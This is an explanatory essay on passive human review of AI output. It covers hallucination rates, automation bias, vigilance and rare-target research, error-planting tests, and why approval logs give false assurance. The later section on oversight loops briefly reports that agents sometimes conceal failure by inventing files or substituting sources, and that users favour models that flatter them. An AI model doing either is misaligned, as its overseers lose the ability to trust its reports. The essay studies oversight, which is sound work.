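# Passive human review as a safeguard against AI hallucination, and how it gives false assurance

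## What passive review is and what it is meant to catch

Passive human review is a safeguard against errors in AI output. A person can stop or correct the output, but does not have to do anything beyond letting it through. Organisations use it to manage the risk of hallucination, which is false or invented AI output presented as fact.

In a typical case, an AI system might draft an eight-page letter of advice for a law firm. The letter cites eleven court decisions, one of which is invented. The partner in charge, who has six more letters waiting, reads it through, finds the argument sound and the citations in the right format, and clicks "approve". The software records a name and a time, and the letter goes to the client. Everyone has followed the procedure, but it didn't require anyone to look up the decisions, which was the only way to discover that one was invented.

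### Why a hallucination reads like the rest of the page

Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, similarly defines hallucinations as inaccurate outputs that appear plausible, and adds that they can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Some commentators dislike the word because it suggests a mind behind the error or makes a plain mistake sound poetic, but it is still widely used. The term does not cover every problem in a draft, such as missing information. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study in which AI-written clinical notes often left out details such as how long a symptom had lasted. An omission like that can do as much harm as an invented detail, and a reader may find it harder to spot because there is nothing on the page to question.

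Language models hallucinate because they generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns learned from human writing. The same process produces both real and invented citations. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor who also co-founded an AI company, told Axios that these systems are "plausibility engines". If the training text discusses a court decision often, the most likely continuation is usually the correct name and year, but if it hardly mentions the subject, the model may produce a name, a year and a court that merely fit together.

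Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches relevant documents and then writes from them, reduces hallucination a good deal but doesn't eliminate it. Shao expects hallucination to persist as long as next-word prediction remains the core mechanism, and an undated commentary by the law firm Marks & Clerk calls it a structural feature that no simple patch will remove. Both are forecasts, and error rates have fallen fast, but no source reports a rate of zero in all cases.

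Reviewers usually can't spot false passages by looking for uncertain wording. The benchmark paper *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on coding requests that no honest answer could satisfy, either because the task was theoretically impossible or because it relied on something plausible that does not exist. Of the hallucinations, 66% were confident fabrications. Even the three models with the lowest hallucination rates hedged in only 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models.

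Even when an answer contains a hedge, the hedge alone is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for expressions of doubt in wrong answers to elementary questions, and found them in 39% of the failures of Anthropic's models, 14% of Google's and 7% of OpenAI's. The study did not label correct answers for hedging, so it could not show whether the models hedged more when they were wrong. If a model hedges just as often when it is right, a hedge doesn't help the reviewer identify errors.

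### How common errors are in late 2026

The error rate, meaning the share of outputs that contain an error before anyone reviews them, depends heavily on the task, so no single figure covers every use. Fake citations are still the stock example, but they have become much rarer. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the test on two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Invented citations had become rare, although some models still produce them. The test was one of 50 published findings about language models that Queen and Zou rechecked. They classed hallucination in niche subjects and invented software package names as weaker than before but still present.

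Medical coding is one such niche. SNOMED is a standard catalogue of clinical concepts, each with its own number, and *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) measures how often models assign a number that belongs to no concept. Without retrieval, models invented between 10.9% and 19.3% of the codes, depending on the model and the set-up. With retrieval, the problem almost vanished, although Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet each still produced one non-existent code. The tests included GPT-5.2, which is a generation behind OpenAI's current models, so the no-retrieval figures may already be too high. An invented code is a clear example of an invisible error because it looks like every other string of digits in the column.

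In the broadest recent measurement, Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency by requiring all sixteen answers to be correct across four attempts at each of four closely related questions. On that measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

These are not hallucination rates for letters of advice, because the test used only questions that some earlier model had failed and allowed no search or other tools, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On text alone, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% for consistency. The pattern of failures, however, is relevant to human review. If errors had fallen at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would have got sixteen right in a row only about 60% of the time. The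 measured figure is far higher because failures cluster on particular questions, which a model may get wrong repeatedly. Yet failing one question only weakly predicted failing very similar ones. Among the twelve best models, most groups of four similar questions that contained any failure contained exactly one failing question. A reviewer who has found three similar outputs sound has therefore learned rather little about the fourth.

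The errors were also often small. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, although a second AI judge put that share at 32%. A reader who skims for anything odd will tend to miss mistakes that small.

An error rate of a few per cent is low enough that reviewers come to expect sound outputs, but high enough for the errors to add up. At a rate of 3%, someone who approves thirty outputs a day will see about one faulty output a day, and some two hundred over a working year.

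There is still a decent reason to expect a person to help, because people and models find different things hard. Before filtering their questions, Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each one, and the types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for the models. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and found it easy to count objects in a picture, which the models often got wrong. Two checkers that make different mistakes ought to catch more together than either would alone. But the people in that study worked out the answers themselves, with pen and paper and without seeing a model's answer, whereas a reviewer in an office usually starts from the finished draft.

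### Approving, monitoring and auditing

"Human oversight" can refer to different jobs. In one arrangement, a person approves each output before it takes effect. In another, the system acts on its own while a person monitors it and can step in. In a third, an auditor examines a sample of outputs after they have taken effect. Marks & Clerk reserves the phrase "human in the loop" for the approval of outputs before anything consequential happens, and points out that only this arrangement tests an individual claim before it can do damage. An audit may reveal that a system keeps making the same mistake, but only after the mistake has reached clients. The firm also calls approval the slowest and most expensive kind of control. It is hard to approve every output of a system that drafts thousands of pages in the time a lawyer takes to read one, and that speed is often the reason for buying the system.

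Approval and monitoring can both be passive. Review is passive when the reviewer may intervene but can finish by letting the output through. It is active when the reviewer must do some work on the content to finish, such as recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer, opening a source, or writing a reason that refers to the text.

Review can be passive even when it is compulsory. As a rough test, a review step is passive if someone who had not read the document could complete it, no matter how many signatures it requires. The partner at the law firm had to press the button before the letter could go out, but could do so without knowing what the letter contained. Some steps that look active are borderline by this test, such as a comment box that accepts "looks fine".

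"Passive" describes the arrangement, not the reviewer. A conscientious partner might look up all eleven decisions before approving, and passive review would then work very well. But nothing in the arrangement makes the partner do this, and the record of the approval would look the same whether or not the decisions were checked.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, also separate active from passive oversight, but they apply the terms to whole programmes of work. Their example of active oversight is red-teaming, in which people attack a system before its release to find its faults. Their example of passive oversight is an automatic detector that alerts a person when something looks abnormal. The partner at the law firm gets no such alert and has to suspect an error without prompting.

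### What counts as a control

In risk management, a control is a measure that makes a harmful event less likely or less damaging. A fire door is a control, and so is a rule that two people must sign for a large payment. Manheim and Homewood use the word more narrowly, for operational measures that act before or during a system's use to prevent failure, and call work that happens afterwards or at the level of policy "oversight". They concede that the boundary depends on what one counts as part of the system. A factory line with a quality inspector at the end can count as a machine under a person's oversight, or as a single system that includes the person. For hallucination, it is more useful to count the reviewer as part of the system, because the client cares only about the errors that remain in the delivered work.

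A written policy, a named reviewer and a list of approvals show that a review step exists, but not that it works. Finding out whether it works requires measuring the detection rate, which is the share of erroneous outputs that the reviewer catches. Nobody can calculate that rate without knowing, independently of the review, which outputs were wrong.

Manheim and Homewood accept that a human in the loop can provide effective control, but they ask for intentional design and "a substantive argument that the system as constructed accomplishes this". They also describe systems in which the human is there to "check a box", approving a decision that the computer has in effect already made. An organisation has false assurance when it believes a risk is under control because a review step exists, but has no evidence that the step catches errors. This can happen even if its reviewers are excellent,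 since the organisation has no way of telling that they are.

### The claim under examination

In a post of 16 April 2026, *Active Vs. Passive Human-In-The-Loop*, Verdantix analyst Aleksander Milligan calls passive review the main safeguard against hallucination in business software sold by subscription. Milligan argues that it creates "an illusion of governance" because it suggests control while encouraging automation bias (accepting a machine's suggestion instead of weighing the evidence oneself) and making people less engaged with the work. Milligan also worries about the long-term effect on expertise, since people learn from investigating the root cause of an industrial accident, and a company that hands the investigation to an AI agent may get the report without that learning. The post recommends active review, which requires reviewers to make edits, give written reasons, check the evidence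 or choose between alternative answers.

The post gives no data for any of these claims. It doesn't measure how common passive review is, what reviewers miss, or how passive and active designs compare. It lists products from six vendors (Moxo, Zapier, Cobbai, COMET, Duvo and IFS) as examples of active review, but some of them fit Milligan's own definition poorly. Active review is supposed to require more than clearing an approval gate, yet the Zapier entry describes pause points, such as approval requests and data collection steps, with a log of every review action, and the partner at the law firm also had a logged approval request.

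So the claim has to be judged on other evidence, and it is two claims. The first is that reviewers who only have to let an output through will catch few of its errors, and fewer as the system improves. The second is that organisations take the existence of the review as proof that it works. Either could be true without the other. A firm might know that its reviewers miss most errors and rely on other safeguards, or its reviewers might be vigilant without the firm knowing it.

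A low detection rate would not show that the work was better before AI, because there are no good figures for how often lawyers used to cite cases they had not fully read, as Marks & Clerk observes.

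## Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Long before language models, psychologists predicted that people would check a machine less carefully as it improved. Their evidence from radar operators, pilots and control-room staff points to several separate mechanisms, and a measure that counters one may do nothing about another.

### The work that automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic statement of the problem. A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate everything a machine can do, leaving the operators mostly to watch the system and take over when it fails. People are poor at watching for long periods, and because the machine does the everyday work, they also lose the practice they would need to take over.

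Bainbridge also saw that even an attentive operator may be unable to check an automatic system properly. A company installs the system because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its reasoning and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. In Bainbridge's words, the monitor "has been given an impossible task". A law partner who reviews an AI-drafted letter on an unfamiliar area of law is in a similar position, but can look things up before the letter goes out, whereas a chemical plant keeps running while its operator decides.

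Plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them write a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Any approval step that someone can complete without reading has the same weakness.

### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay searched their radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more signals they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer move in regular steps around a clock-like dial and report the rare double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies report on tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over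 the rest of a two-hour session.

Mackworth also tested remedies for the decline. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025). A memo reminding staff to read AI drafts carefully is much like urging them to be attentive. Feedback is hard to provide in passive review, because the partner doesn't learn which citations were false unless a client or a court finds out.

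Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. Signal detection theory, the standard way of analysing such tasks, separates two reasons for missing a signal. The observer may have become worse at telling signals from background (a loss of sensitivity) or may want more evidence before reporting one (a shift in criterion). In many studies only the criterion shifted, and the National Academies chapter suggests that people may be learning how rare the signals are. *The vigilance decrement* adds that some observers may stop looking for a while, which would be hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two causes.

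### Complacency depends on having other work to do

Complacency, the reduced checking of a system that has usually been right, can develop quickly, even when people are busy. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at catching the routine's failures than those with changing reliability.

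The constant condition included a poor machine too, so this result does not prove that people stop watching good machines, though it is often retold that way. Steady performance mattered, perhaps because people who see no change have no reason to change how often they check. Language models do not perform steadily, since their errors cluster on particular questions. But reviewers see only the errors that somebody notices, so a model may still look steady to them.

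Parasuraman and colleagues also ran the monitoring task on its own, and people caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So the participants in the main experiment were able to spot the failures, but the steering and fuel tasks took their attention. A partner with six more letters waiting is in the same situation. Giving a reviewer no other work might prevent complacency, but hours of uneventful reading could cause the decline that Mackworth measured.

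### Rare errors are harder to find

Errors are harder to find when they are rare, even if the reader is fresh and has no other task. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published an experiment using an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when the experimenters cut the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%. The radio station WBUR (2011) gave an example from one of Wolfe's talks. A typical searcher misses about four of 20 bags with weapons in a pile of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000. In the larger pile, 2% of the bags contain weapons, which is close to the error rates of the best current models on easy questions.

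Part of the reason is that when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to the eye-tracking research in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also raise fewer false alarms, which indicates that they require more evidence before reporting a target (a shift in criterion).

Signal detection theory gives a formula for how large that shift ought to be. Suppose a reviewer notices something slightly odd in a draft. Let the likelihood ratio be how many times more probable that oddity is in a faulty output than in a sound one. With an error rate of p, the reviewer should raise a query only if

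likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a needless query / cost of a missed error).

If half of all outputs are wrong and a missed error is as harmful as a needless query, any evidence of error with a likelihood ratio above 1 is enough to justify a query. At an error rate of 3%, with the harms still equal, the threshold rises to about 32, so the reviewer should let most small oddities pass. The threshold returns to 1 only if a missed error is about 32 times as harmful as a needless query. In many professional settings it is far more harmful than that, and a reviewer who has adjusted to how rare errors are but not to how harmful they are will miss too many.

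Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases were cancers. Readers missed 30% of the cancers during normal work and 12% in the session, according to the summary *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. A special session also differs from a working day in other ways, such as workload and the absence of a waiting patient, so rarity may not account for the whole gap.

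People seem to adjust separately to how often each kind of error occurs, and some kinds are much rarer than errors in general. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items, including 30 that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If reviewers behave similarly, they may miss a larger share of invented citations as these become rarer.

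The effect has limits. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, and suggests that the task may have been too easy to show one. In some experiments, the misses came partly from a habit of pressing "absent" too quickly, and people caught their own mistakes when they could revise their last answer. Where the effect does appear, though, it is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also produced more false alarms.

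### Following the machine's answer

Participants in the luggage experiments had no suggestions from a machine, but a reviewer of AI output starts with the AI's answer, which allows for automation bias. Psychologists divide the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine even though other information contradicts it.

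In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both in a simulated cockpit. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. It was right 94% of the time. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

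On six of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six, or 41%, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18, or 3%. On six other events, the aid made recommendations that contradicted the instruments. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of these recommendations, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that it was right about 82% of the time, so overconfidence in it does not explain these results. They acknowledged that it made mistakes but still did not check it against instruments on the same screen. Staff saying in a survey that they know AI can be wrong is therefore weak evidence that they check its work.

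But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for those without it. The aid prevented more errors than it caused, and the remaining errors were concentrated where it had failed. So even if a company is right to adopt an AI system, it could be wrong to think that its staff will catch the system's mistakes.

Professionals make these errors too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had the information they needed to catch an error and still missed it about 55% of the time. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both experts and beginners. They also argued that it overlaps with complacency, since both depend on where people put their attention. In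 later experiments, some people never looked at the information that contradicted the automation, some looked and discounted it, and some looked without taking it in. A log showing that a reviewer opened a source would not distinguish the last two groups from people who checked properly.

A reviewer who approves a letter that cites an invented case makes an error of commission, and one who fails to notice that the letter leaves out a filing deadline makes an error of omission. People whom Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught about automation bias made fewer errors of commission but just as many of omission. A course on hallucination might therefore make reviewers more suspicious of what a draft contains without helping them notice what is missing.

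### What generated text adds

The machines in these experiments produced alarms and short instructions, but a language model produces finished prose, which gives readers further reasons to accept it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. That shortcut has some basis with human authors, because someone who writes clearly about a subject and cites the right cases has usually studied it. A language model writes equally smoothly whether or not the content is true, so its fluency is weak evidence of accuracy.

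A reviewer can notice an omission, such as a symptom missing from a clinical note, only if they already have an idea of what the note should contain, from seeing the patient or from a checklist.

The draft also makes it harder to form such an idea. Anchoring keeps a person's judgement close to the first answer they saw, and Mitchell and colleagues report that people agree with an AI system's decision more often when they see it before reaching their own. A full draft probably anchors more than a single recommendation because it determines both which questions the letter addresses and how it answers them. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns of related effects in medicine. A clinician who reads a plausible diagnosis may find it harder to think of a less common one, and may look less closely at an output that confirms an existing suspicion.

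Checking can also take as much work as writing. Looking up whether a case exists takes a minute or two, but checking a sentence such as "courts have generally accepted this argument" may require the same research the lawyer would have done without the AI. Bainbridge described a 1980 experiment by Ephrath in which people performed worse with computer help, because they made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer was extra work. When an organisation buys an AI system to save time, its reviewers have a reason not to check properly, because a full check could take up the time saved. AHRQ makes the same point about clinicians, who may review less carefully to get the benefit the hospital bought the tool for.

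### What changes over months and years

The mechanisms described so far can appear within a single session. Others would develop slowly, and there is less evidence for them. Bainbridge argued that people can retrieve knowledge quickly only if they use it often. She also argued that the first generation of automated plants relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire the same skills. The World Economic Forum article applies this to a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and may lose the ability to sense a strategic omission, which lawyers develop by drafting contracts themselves.

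The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study that measured how often doctors found adenomas without AI, before and after AI became routine in their work. The rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4% of examinations, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the mix of patients. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal, not a demonstrated effect, and concludes that existing studies don't establish how large or lasting the loss is.

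Skill loss would also matter more for some errors than others. If reviewers' legal judgement faded, they could still use a legal database to find out that a case doesn't exist, but they would be less likely to notice that a real case doesn't support the argument.

A reviewer can keep every skill and still lack situation awareness, an up-to-date understanding of the matter at hand. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who steps in only when an alarm sounds lacks that feel. Someone who writes a letter likewise gains an understanding of the matter by writing it. AHRQ points to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produce better than what they read, and suggests that clinicians may recall less about a patient when software writes the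 notes. They would then remember less to check the next note against.

Many organisations respond to these weaknesses by adding another reviewer. In the study by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews missed as many unprompted events and followed as many wrong instructions as people working alone. One explanation is that each person assumes the other has checked, but two people distracted by the same tasks could also miss the same things independently.

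Making one person feel responsible may do more, but an organisation can't easily create that feeling. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make professional pilots feel accountable for their performance, but it made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, although careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. Some pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A reviewer who sincerely reports checking something may be mistaken in the same way.

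### A loop between careless approval and training

Mitchell and colleagues draw on many of these findings to argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" when people supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The user tires of an agent's repeated requests for permission, approves them more quickly and, with less practice, becomes less able to judge them.

They then propose a feedback loop that would make the system harder to oversee. Developers train models partly on human feedback and evaluate agents partly by how users respond to them. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour plans that read well. Later versions would produce more confident summaries and simpler plans, which are easier to skim, and reviewers would approve them with even less thought. This would happen without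 anyone intending it if the developer used approval as a measure of correctness.

Direct evidence supports parts of the loop. The experiments above show that people check reliable automation less. Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that users prefer and trust models that flatter them, and that agents sometimes conceal failure by inventing files or substituting sources. But they call the loop "potential", and their paper does not show that careless approvals have entered training and changed a model's output. An approval inside a law firm's software may never reach the model's developer. They also observe that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of people, which they see as a further loss of human correction. This would also weaken the loop, because fewer human approvals would feed into training.

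They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. That is a good answer for an agent that edits files or moves money, but a weaker one for a drafted letter, which a reader can evaluate at leisure. They also cite people's own reports of failing attention and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but neither measures whether reviewers catch fewer errors over the years.

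### When checking less is reasonable

Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose a check costs c, an uncaught error costs L, the error rate is p and the check catches a share d of errors. The check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c. If a check costs $300 of a lawyer's time and catches 90% of errors, then at an error rate of 3% it is worth making when an error would cost more than about $11,000. At an error rate of 0.3%, that threshold rises to about $111,000. Skimming may be the right choice for an internal memo, and it becomes right for more documents as the models improve.

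The formula also shows how a reasonable reviewer can end up checking too little. Checking takes c of the reviewer's time, but the client usually bears most of L, so the amount of checking that suits the reviewer may be too little for the client. The reviewer also has to estimate p from experience, and will tend to count every unnoticed error as a correct output. Someone who catches a third of the errors in a system that is wrong 3% of the time will think it is wrong 1% of the time, and may then check less and notice even fewer errors.

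The students in Skitka's study are hard to defend on these grounds. They believed the aid was wrong almost one time in five, and checking it would have taken little effort because the accurate instruments were on the same screen. However, the joystick task also demanded their attention, and the outcome had no real consequences.

A firm can also decide openly to check less, for example by looking up every citation in court filings but only a sample in internal memos. It becomes a problem when reviewers quietly check less in all documents while the firm's risk register is still based on a full check.

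### From radar screens to documents

The vigilance experiments are the least like document review. Their signals appeared only briefly, whereas a letter stays on the screen and the reader sets the pace. The National Academies chapter also describes complex monitoring tasks in which performance barely declined over several hours, although people still missed many signals. Mackworth's half hour is therefore a poor guide to how long someone can usefully review drafts.

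The rare-target studies are closer to document review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, like a document, remains in view until the expert chooses to move on. The complacency experiments involved instruments rather than prose, but the condition that mattered was other work competing for attention, which is normal in an office.

The largest difference between the laboratory tasks and reviewing AI output is whether looking carefully can reveal the error. A weapon is visible in the X-ray and a faulty reading is visible on the gauge, so a person who looks properly has a good chance of finding it. Careful reading alone can't expose an invented citation, so the laboratory miss rates probably understate how often reviewers miss errors of that kind. Someone reading at their own pace may do better than the laboratory figures suggest on errors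 that are visible on the page, such as a total that doesn't add up or a client whose name changes halfway through.

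## How many errors get through, and why approval records do not show it

The number of errors that reach clients depends on how many outputs there are, how often they are wrong and how many of the wrong ones the reviewer catches. With V outputs in a period, an error rate of p and a detection rate of d:

errors made = V × p

errors caught = V × p × d

errors passed = V × p × (1 − d)

Clients care about the errors passed, and an approval log doesn't contain that number.

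### A worked example

In this invented example, a law firm sends out 1,000 AI-drafted letters a year, 5% of which contain an error before review. Reviewers catch 60% of the faulty letters, so 30 of the 50 are stopped and 20 go out. The firm then switches to a better model with an error rate of 2%. Reviewers who rarely find errors tend to check less, for the reasons given in the previous section, and the firm's reviewers now catch only 20% of the faulty letters. A year later the firm sends out twice as many letters, so 40 are faulty and 32 of those go out.

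| | Letters | Error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors passed | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 30 | 20 | 3% |
| Better model | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 4 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Better model, twice the letters | 2,000 | 2% | 20% | 8 | 32 | 0.4% |

The better model cut the number of bad letters sent out from 20 a year to 16. If the reviewers had kept catching 60% of errors, the number would have fallen to eight, so their relaxed checking cancelled two thirds of the potential improvement.

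Relaxed checking can also outweigh the improvement, so that more errors get through than before. This happens whenever the share of errors that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.5 and the share missed only doubled, from 40% to 80%, so fewer errors got through. The risk is greatest for firms with good reviewers. If the reviewers in the example had started out catching 80% of errors, a fall to below 50% would have left clients worse off than with the old model.

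More errors can also get through when volume grows, even if the reviewers do not change. Naito (2026), in *The Supervision Paradox*, describes a drug regulator that receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves one in 1,000. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and better screening cuts the error rate to one in 10,000, harmful approvals rise from one a year to ten. Naito argues that in such fields the public judges safety by the number of serious failures, not the rate. Counting only failures leaves out the benefits, because a hundred times as many applications should also include many more useful drugs. For a firm, however, the number of negligence claims depends on the number of bad letters.

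### What the log can and cannot reveal

An approval log lists the outputs and what the reviewer did with each. If reviewers never reject a sound output, the rejection rate is p × d. In the example, it drops from 3% to 0.4%. A manager who treats the rejection rate as a measure of quality will conclude that errors have fallen by 87%, but errors reaching clients have fallen by only 20%. When the volume doubles, the number of bad letters going out also doubles, while the rejection rate stays at 0.4%.

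The manager sees only the rejection rate, which is the error rate (p) multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch (d), and both are unknown. A rejection rate of 0.4% could mean that 0.4% of letters contain errors and reviewers catch them all. It could also mean that 8% contain errors and reviewers catch one in twenty, in which case 76 bad letters go out per thousand. A longer log gives a more precise estimate of p × d but no way to separate p from d.

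A low rejection rate can result from a low error rate (p) or a low detection rate (d), and approvals and rejections alone cannot show which. An organisation therefore has false assurance if it takes a low rejection rate as evidence that few errors get through and has no separate estimate of either p or d.

The same confusion can weaken the pressure to improve. Organisations respond to the errors they find, and in the example the reviewers went from finding 30 errors a year to finding four. Naito argues that quality indicators can seem to improve in this way while undetected errors accumulate, until a lawsuit or an investigation leads people to re-examine earlier work and they find many errors at once. The argument is theoretical, and Naito offers no data on how often this happens.

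Real reviewers also reject some sound outputs, which adds a third unknown. If f is the share of sound outputs they reject, then

rejection rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

A reviewer who rejected 3% of the letters at random would have the same rejection rate as the careful reviewers in the first row of the table, but would catch only one or two of the 50 errors. So a high rejection rate isn't proof of good review either. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) studied AI systems in which one model answers and then the same model or a different one reviews the answer. Models reviewing their own answers detected the most errors, but they did so by rejecting often, including 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant gain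 in accuracy.

Reviewers may also notice a difference in quality without acting on it. The ACLU, a US civil liberties group, describes a blind study in which 92 police supervisors rated 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with AI. The supervisors couldn't tell which reports were drafted with AI, but they rated those reports as less accurate. Yet they approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%, according to the study's abstract. If the difference in accuracy is real, the approval rates don't show it. The difference was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance, and it reflects the supervisors' opinions, not a count of errors.

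Some logs do not even contain a rejection rate. Draft One, a product of the police technology company Axon, writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, found from the product's manuals that the log records whether an officer requested a draft and signed a statement of having reviewed it, but not what the officer changed. The officer pastes the text into the report, and the draft disappears when the window closes. An Axon manager said the company designed it this way to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for its customers. A police chief therefore can't count the corrections, let alone the errors that officers missed. Keeping the drafts would allow a useful count of corrections, but that count would have the same weakness as a rejection rate.

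### Measuring what reviewers miss

One way to separate p from d is to plant errors. A colleague inserts known mistakes into some drafts, counts how many the reviewer catches, and removes the rest before anything goes out. If the reviewer catches 4 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 20%. Dividing the rejection rate of 0.4% by 20% gives an error rate of 2%, provided false alarms are rare and the planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones.

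The alternative is to re-check a random sample of approved outputs. In the second row of the table, reviewers approved 996 letters, 16 of which were wrong. A thorough check of all 996 would find an error rate of 1.6% among approved letters, and adding back the four errors that the reviewers caught gives the true error rate of 2%. The person re-checking has to compare each letter with the sources, not just reread it. If that person misses errors too, the reviewers will look better than they are.

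Re-checking has the great advantage of using real errors, but it takes a lot of work when errors are rare. A random sample of 100 approved letters from the example would have nearly a one-in-five chance of containing no faulty letters. Finding 20 real errors would mean checking all 1,000 letters, whereas a colleague can plant 20 errors in an afternoon.

Even a test with 20 planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer who misses a share m of errors has a probability of (1 − m)²⁰ of catching all 20, which is about 5% when m is 14%. A perfect score therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 14%. Ruling out a miss rate above 5% takes 59 planted errors, all caught, and ruling out one above 1% takes 299. If the reviewer catches only 12 of the 20, the uncertainty is greater, with a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of about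 36% to 81%.

A small test is much better at identifying a bad reviewer than at confirming a good one. A reviewer who detects 20% of errors on average would catch ten or more of 20 planted errors only about three times in a thousand. A firm that has never measured how well its reviewers detect errors can therefore learn a good deal from a 20-error test, as long as it doesn't treat a perfect score as proof of near-perfect review.

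Choosing the right errors to plant is harder. Draft One has an optional setting that inserts silly sentences at random, such as a mention of a flying squirrel, to test whether officers read the draft. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024) quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies wouldn't use it. The setting can identify an officer who hasn't read the draft, but one who deletes the silly sentence may still not have compared the report with the recording, and could miss a wrong street name or a remark attributed to the wrong person.

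Less obvious planted errors can mislead too. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models review the code that describes computer chips, found that testing with artificial bugs understated how many real bugs the models missed, and recommends using real defects where possible. Errors made up to test human reviewers may also be too easy to find. Reusing errors from past outputs is more realistic, but it favours the kinds of error that somebody has already found. Planting errors also makes them more common, and people find common errors more easily, so the measured detection rate may be somewhat higher than the everyday rate.

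### Why a second reviewer may add little

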